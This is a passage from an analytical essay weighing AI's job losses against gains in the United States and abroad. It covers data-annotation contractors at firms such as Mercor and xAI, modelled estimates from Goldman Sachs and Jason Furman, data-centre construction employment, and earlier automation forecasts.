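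This is the most direct evidence that a company planned to replace its raters with AI, but it doesn't show that AI had replaced the 200 workers. Tom's Hardware doubted that the automatic rater was ready. Many of the workers blamed their job losses on their complaints about pay and a failed attempt to unionise, and two filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such disputes.

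In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, laid off at least 500 of the 1,500 people on its data annotation team, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. It kept hiring specialists in fields such as medicine and finance, and promised to increase their number tenfold. In March 2026 it was still seeking traders and credit analysts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). By June it had paused hiring specialists, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). At that point the team included hundreds of experts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

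Most of xAI's rivals rely on contractors from other firms, whose dismissal attracts less attention. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that in late 2025 Mercor ended a Meta project that had more than 5,000 workers at its peak, then offered some of them similar work for less money. A Mercor spokesperson called the information inaccurate without saying which details were wrong. If the account is right, those offered the new work lost pay rather than work, as Casilli's theory of automation would predict. But AI need not have been the cause, since a supplier with plenty of applicants can cut pay anyway.

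Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, after 21 years. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), by Kauffman, who had worked there full time, reports that more than 500,000 workers had once signed up. *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Amazon's notice mentioned an assessment of its services but not AI. In the magazine In These Times, Krista Pawloski, another longtime worker, writes in *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* that Amazon had been withdrawing for years while Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific took a larger share of the market. Much of the work had therefore moved to other platforms before the closure.

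### Contracts for experts

Data suppliers have turned to specialists. Scale AI started with contractors who labelled text and images, then gradually hired better-paid people with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees, according to Fortune (2025). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists who train models at rates that reach $150 an hour or more. A few earn $1,000 an hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). The median hourly pay in the union's survey of American data workers was $15.

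A high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a good income, because projects are short and can stop at any time. A worker in *I Work in Hollywood* recalls a project that was supposed to provide 20 hours a week for two months but provided only 10 hours a week for two weeks. At $100 an hour, the worker would have earned $2,000 instead of roughly $17,000. Katya's project stopped two days after she started, while she was saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat.

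The number of experts is also easy to overstate. In November 2026, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice the previous year's. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, the announcement by its chief executive (Foody, 2026), describes a network of more than five million experts "getting paid" to train models. But about 30,000 people work through Mercor each week, according to company figures in 凤凰网, or 0.6% of five million.

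### Training one's own replacement

Katya blamed ChatGPT for the loss of her marketing work, and was then invited to train a model to do that work. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 52% of data workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. The survey measured workers' fears rather than job losses, but companies' requests show what they want models to learn. OpenAI has asked contractors to upload real work from past or current jobs, along with the request that led to it, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*.

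People may accept this work even if they expect it to harm their profession. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members who each earn $100,000 a year. One of them gets $5,000 to train a model that later lowers everyone's earnings by 1%. The trainer gains $5,000 and loses $1,000 a year, while the others together lose $999,000 a year. Refusing wouldn't help if the company could easily hire someone else. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a laid-off motoring journalist who critiques AI-written articles for Mercor, said in an interview relayed by Futurism that AI wouldn't stop if he did.

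Foody argues instead that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. The United States has more than 800 occupations, each with work that nobody has yet tested a model on. Models also lack information about each company's systems, policies and standards. The argument resembles Gray and Suri's view that automation keeps producing new tasks for people. Foody's company makes money by supplying experts to train models, but Advisor Perspectives also calls professional trainers the one clear example of new work that AI has created.

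Programming offers some support for the reply. Models can check much of their own code, so programmers should have been among the first trainers to lose their work, yet suppliers still recruit them. The argument about company knowledge is a weaker reason to expect new jobs. A bank that wants an AI agent to follow its lending rules can ask its own loan officers to write the tests, which would give them more work but wouldn't create a new position. Agents may also learn a company's habits from its documents and past decisions.

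### Spending, workers and hours since 2023

Even a steady supply of harder tasks could employ fewer people, because experts cost more. Slator expects spending on data for AI to grow by 18% a year. If the average hourly rate rose by 30% in a year as clients replaced generalists with lawyers and doctors, hours of work would fall by about 9% (1.18 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 0.91).

Mercor's figures do not show whether AI can replace the people who train it. In autumn 2025, Mercor said it managed over 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day, according to Business Insider. The newsletter AI for Social Impact gives 2026 figures of over 30,000 contractors and over $2 million a day.

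| | Autumn 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily pay, all contractors | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| Daily pay per contractor | $50 | $67 |
| Full-time equivalents at $50 an hour | 3,750 | 5,000 |
| Full-time equivalents at $100 an hour | 1,875 | 2,500 |

If the average hourly rate stayed the same, hours grew by a third. If it doubled from $50 to $100, hours fell by a third, from 3,750 full-time equivalents to 2,500, even though Mercor paid out more money.

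The number of people doing data work has probably grown since 2023. GlobalLogic and xAI cut about 700 people in total, and Mercor cut 5,000 more from its Meta project, some of whom it rehired. Revelio Labs estimates that DataAnnotation Tech alone grew by nearly 13,000 people between 2023 and June 2026. News reports miss many cuts, so this comparison is rough, but human rating clearly hasn't ended. An internal document that 404 Media obtained in September 2026 showed that a single OpenAI project can involve more than 10,000 contractors.

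Hours per worker are the least certain part of the data. Mercor requires contractors like Katya to install monitoring software on their computers, so it should be able to calculate their hours, but it has published only headcount and pay figures.

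## What the losses and gains add up to

Mercor's unpublished hours are one of many gaps in what we know about AI's net effect on employment. The losses are the jobs employers cut and the hires they don't make. The gains are data work, other jobs building and running AI, and the jobs created when cheaper output leads people to buy more.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs regularly estimates AI's effect on jobs in the United States. One of its economists, Elsie Peng, scored occupations on how far AI can replace people and how far it can only help them, then estimated how employment had moved with each score. By this measure, AI can easily replace insurance claims clerks and bill collectors, while it mostly helps lawyers and construction managers. According to *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month* (Lichtenberg, 2026), replacing workers removed about 25,000 jobs a month over the year to April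 2026, and helping them added about 9,000. The net loss was 16,000 jobs a month, or about 192,000 over a year. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) estimates the effect on unemployment at 0.1 percentage points.

Peng inferred these numbers rather than counting jobs, so they could include losses caused by other things that hurt the same occupations. Peng also thinks the true loss was smaller, because the estimate misses much of the hiring for data centres and the extra demand from higher productivity and incomes.

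Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Adding these to Peng's estimate would count some jobs twice, since layoffs also lower the payroll figures that Peng used.

| Entry | Latest American figure | Measured or modelled |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs cut | 208,000 announced layoffs blamed on AI, May 2023 to October 2026 | Counted, but depends on employers' stated reasons |
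| Jobs cut and hires not made | 25,000 a month in the year to April 2026 | Modelled |
| Jobs from cheaper output | 9,000 a month in the same year | Modelled, and incomplete |
| Data work | 200,000 people in 2024, or at most 97,000 full-time equivalents | Modelled from one company's data |
| Building data centres | 319,000 jobs above trend since 2022 | Modelled against a trend |
| Running data centres | 100–200 jobs in a typical county | Estimated from government employment records |
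| AI occupations | 1.5% of job advertisements in July 2025 | Advertisements counted, jobs not |

### An extreme case for the United States

In Meng and Chen's extreme case, employers turn every hour that workers report saving with AI into lost employment. Those savings are between 1.4% and 2.2% of total hours. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the 1.6 million layoffs in September were 1% of payrolls, so American employers have about 160 million jobs. The loss would be between 2.2 million and 3.5 million jobs, or roughly 2 to 3.5 million full-time equivalents, since some of the jobs are part-time.

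American data work provides the equivalent of at most about 97,000 full-time jobs, which would offset 3–5% of that loss. The more likely figure of 50,000 would offset 1–3%. Data work alone could offset all the American losses only if AI had removed less than about 0.06% of jobs.

The household survey is too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as 2 to 3.5 million jobs, but no study has found one that large. Peng's estimate of the net loss over a year is 5 to 10% of that. Federal Reserve economists also judged the labour market effects small and mixed in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), although they expect most of the transition is still to come.

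### Jobs in building and running AI

The largest gain so far is in construction. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the trend in construction generally, up from 212,000 in June. That increase of 107,000 in six months is larger than the loss the bank was then estimating for industries affected by AI, about 11,000 jobs a month, or 66,000 over six months. By October, according to 赵 in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, the bank thought that AI-related construction hiring roughly made up for the shortfall in the most exposed industries.

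The 319,000 isn't a count of extra workers, though. If data centres hire 100 electricians and 60 of them used to wire offices and factories, total employment rises by only 40. Such moves are likely, because other building work has shrunk. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman reports that, after adjusting for costs, spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13% over a year, and spending on factories fell by 22%.

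Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened if investment in data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending above that trend had reached 1.3% of GDP. About 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't add to American output. In the model, the central bank also raises interest rates in response, which holds back housing and other investment.

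The building boom alone had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points, or roughly 170,000 people. Furman also modelled the accompanying rise in share prices, which makes shareholders spend more. Together, the boom and the rise in share prices had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 points.

Peng estimates that the use of AI has raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage points, which the building boom appears to have cancelled out. Once the effect of share prices is included, AI may so far have lowered American unemployment by about 0.2 points. This sum is rough, because the two models cover different periods and Furman warns that the Fed's model is only one way to approach the problem. But the estimates overlap little, since Peng's mostly leaves out data-centre hiring and Furman's leaves out AI's effect on productivity.

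Whether the gain lasts depends on continued building. Classet, which helps employers hire, cites a study by Virginia's legislative auditors, which found that a single data centre building in the state takes 12 to 18 months to construct, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak, but a typical one then employs only about 50 people full-time. If an average of 1,000 people worked on it for 15 months, they would do 1,250 years of work, as much as 50 permanent staff would do in 25 years. *Labor Shortage May Hinder Data Center Building* describes a project in Laredo, Texas, that needs 1,000 construction workers, while such centres typically have 50 to 400 permanent employees.

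Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* describes how Dany Bahar and Greg Wright used government records to measure the permanent jobs that come with data centres. They assembled data on about 1,500 data centres and compared places that got one with places where a company had announced one and then cancelled it, because counties that attract data centres were already growing faster than others. Over the first decade, employment in data processing rose by 56%, which was only about 100 to 200 extra jobs in a typical county, and wages didn't change.

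These findings make industry forecasts hard to believe. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta formed, expects data centres to create 697,000 permanent jobs, according to CBS News. Even if every one of the roughly 3,100 counties in the United States gained 200 jobs, the total would be about 620,000, although the few counties with many data centres could gain far more than the typical one.

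Local opposition could also end the construction work early. In the November 2026 elections, voters opposed development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026). If the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, Furman's model implies that economic growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, well short of a recession. The end of the boom would eliminate the construction jobs without necessarily bringing back the office jobs lost to AI.

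New AI occupations are the hardest of these gains to count. AI-related advertisements made up 24% of openings in information technology in July 2025 but only 1.5% of all openings, according to Fortune (2025). The same share of the 5.4 million hires that American employers made in September 2026 would be about 81,000 people. But a company that adds AI to an existing analyst's job description hasn't created a position, and advertisements don't show how often this happens.

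### What the forecasters assume

In October 2026, Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would displace up to 9% of workers, about one in eleven, and that slower hiring would reduce employment by a further 3%. According to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), both figures are based on the assumption that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%. Joseph Briggs, the economist responsible, studied the effects of earlier technologies. In 赵's account of the research, each 1% gain in productivity went with a loss of up to 0.6% of jobs and a drag of about 0.2 points on hiring. Multiplying by 15 gives 9% and 3%.

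The 9% is a gross figure, because Briggs expects most of the people affected to find other work. On the bank's podcast, quoted by the Miami Herald, he put the number affected at 15 million. Spread over the decade he has in mind, that is about 125,000 people a month, compared with 1.6 million layoffs in an ordinary month. Historically, a 1% productivity gain raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, and the effect faded after about two years. If the 15% productivity gain arrived evenly over ten years, each year's gain would add 0.45 to 0.6 points. That is close to an earlier Goldman forecast, reported by Fortune (2026), of a peak rise of 0.6 points, or a million people.

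The result therefore depends on how fast AI raises productivity as well as by how much. If AI raised productivity by only 5% in total, the same method would put displacement at 3%. If the full 15% arrived in three years, each year's gain would add 1.5 to 2 percentage points to the unemployment rate, and the effects would overlap. Nobody has measured AI's eventual effect on productivity, and the Federal Reserve economists think it has been small so far.

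Briggs expects most of the layoffs to come in recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady during expansions but dropped in the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and didn't recover afterwards. He also studied 25 occupations that technology had hit hard, including typists, travel agents and photo processors. On average, their employment fell by about 25% in five years, and by about another 4% for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. If AI follows this pattern, the current low rate of layoffs is a poor guide to layoffs in the next recession. Goldman Sachs doesn't forecast a recession for 2027.

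Briggs found that the share of workers who left or lost their jobs each year rose in 19 of the 25 occupations, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Hiring rates fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points. Since 2022, by contrast, young Americans in exposed jobs have lost out mainly through slower hiring. Either the larger losses from AI have yet to begin, as Goldman Sachs believes, or something other than automation explains much of the recent fall in hiring.

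The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), based on a survey of employers, forecasts 170 million new jobs and 92 million lost by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. These totals, often quoted in arguments about AI, also include the effects of ageing populations, climate policy and economic growth. Farmworkers account for 35 million of the new jobs. For AI and information processing, employers expected 11 million new jobs and 9 million losses, a net gain of 2 million, or about 0.2% of the 1.18 billion workers the forecast covers.

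The Forum gets these numbers by applying the growth employers expect in each role to the world's total workforce in that role. If employers expect to need 5% fewer clerks and the world has 100 million, the method gives a loss of about 5 million. Large companies' plans may be a poor guide to small firms and family farms, and a small error in the expected percentage can change the estimate by millions of jobs. The net gain of 2 million is much smaller than the gains and losses used to calculate it, so the real net effect could easily be a loss. The forecast dates from January 2025, before AI agents spread, and gives no separate figure for data work.

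### How earlier forecasts turned out

In the best-known forecast, from 2013, Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk from computers. *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment* (Handel, 2026) used employment data for 2010 to 2023 to compare claims of this kind with the US government's projections of modest change. The government's projections were much more accurate, and Handel found little sign of mass displacement.

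Frey and Osborne did somewhat better at ranking occupations. The Washington think tank ITIF (2022) found a correlation of 0.26 between their risk scores and later job losses, where 1 would be a perfect match. Employment of insurance underwriters, the occupation ITIF lists as most at risk, grew by 16.4% between 2013 and 2021. Underwriters are also among the 25 occupations that Briggs chose as having lost jobs to technology, so whether an occupation counts as growing or shrinking can depend on the period studied.

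Evidence from other countries is similar. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* found that employment grew in every country it studied over the decade after 2012. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk jobs. A Chicago Fed working paper, *Rethinking Automation Risk* (2026), found weaker employment in high-risk American occupations between 2019 and 2024, but growth in the occupations where people could use Microsoft's AI assistant most.

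These forecasts went wrong mainly by treating a task that a machine could do as a job that would disappear. Goldman Sachs's 2023 estimate that AI could affect 300 million American and European jobs is easy to misread in the same way, because "affected" didn't mean lost. Briggs's method avoids this mistake by starting from actual job losses, but those losses came from technologies much narrower than current AI. Past failures are therefore a good reason to distrust large forecasts, but they are weaker evidence that the next one will also be too high.

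### The balance in people, hours and pay

Even for the present, whether the balance is a net gain or a net loss can depend on the unit of measurement. The next table compares American data work in 2024 with Peng's figure of a net loss of 192,000 jobs in a year, assuming that the lost jobs were full-time and paid $60,000. The periods don't match, and some of the data work existed before generative AI, so the comparison shows only how much the unit matters.

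| Unit | Net loss | Data work | Share of loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People doing any of the work | 192,000 | 200,000 | 104% |
| People without a job or business outside gig work | 192,000 | 100,000 | 52% |
| Full-time equivalents | 192,000 | 50,000–97,000 | 26–51% |
| Annual pay | $11.5 billion | At most $2.1 billion | At most 18% |

Counted in people, data work more than replaces the lost jobs. Counted in pay, it replaces less than a fifth.

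Construction improves the net effect on pay. On the hiring platform Skillit, workers averaged $81,800 a year on data-centre projects and $62,000 on others, according to Fortune (2025). But these figures come from one platform, and Bahar and Wright found no change in local wages. Total hours could also rise while jobs disappear. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a finding by ActivTrak, a maker of workplace monitoring software, that people who use AI work 90 minutes a day longer than those who don't. But busier people may be more likely to use AI.

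Job security has probably worsened even if the number of jobs hasn't fallen. A permanent office job may last for years, whereas a data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build and a data work project can end within days. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that displaced workers need about five more weeks to find work, often in another job exposed to AI, and that those aged 35 and over fare worst.

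### The balance by country

The gains and losses also fall in different places. Extra American spending on imported data-centre equipment, about 1% of GDP, pays for factory work abroad that none of these American estimates count. Data work similarly moves some of the gains to lower-wage countries.

| Place and unit | Evidence of losses | Evidence of gains | Likely balance so far |
|---|---|---|---|
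| United States, people | 192,000 jobs in a year, modelled | Construction and data work | Near zero or slightly positive |
| United States, hours | Similar | Full-time building work, part-time data work | Near zero |
| United States, total pay | Fewer first office jobs | Well-paid building work, poorly paid data work | Unknown |
| United States, job security | Longer job searches | Mostly temporary work | Negative |
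| Denmark, hours | No effect larger than 2% by late 2024 | New tasks within existing jobs | No clear effect |
| Philippines, people | Slower growth than the industry had planned | 60,000 more outsourcing jobs in 2025 | Positive, but AI's share unknown |
| China, people | No comparable estimate | 140,000 data workers in seven cities | Unknown |
| Kenya, people | Freelance work, uncounted | Moderation and labelling, uncounted | Unknown |
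| World, people | Call-centre employment 5.3% below its peak | Probably several million data workers | Unknown |

A country can gain while the world's total pay falls. If work moved from Americans earning $15 an hour to Kenyans earning $2.40, the top rate in the moderators' documents, total pay for the same hours would fall by 84%. The Kenyan jobs would still pay about four times Nairobi's lowest legal minimum wage.
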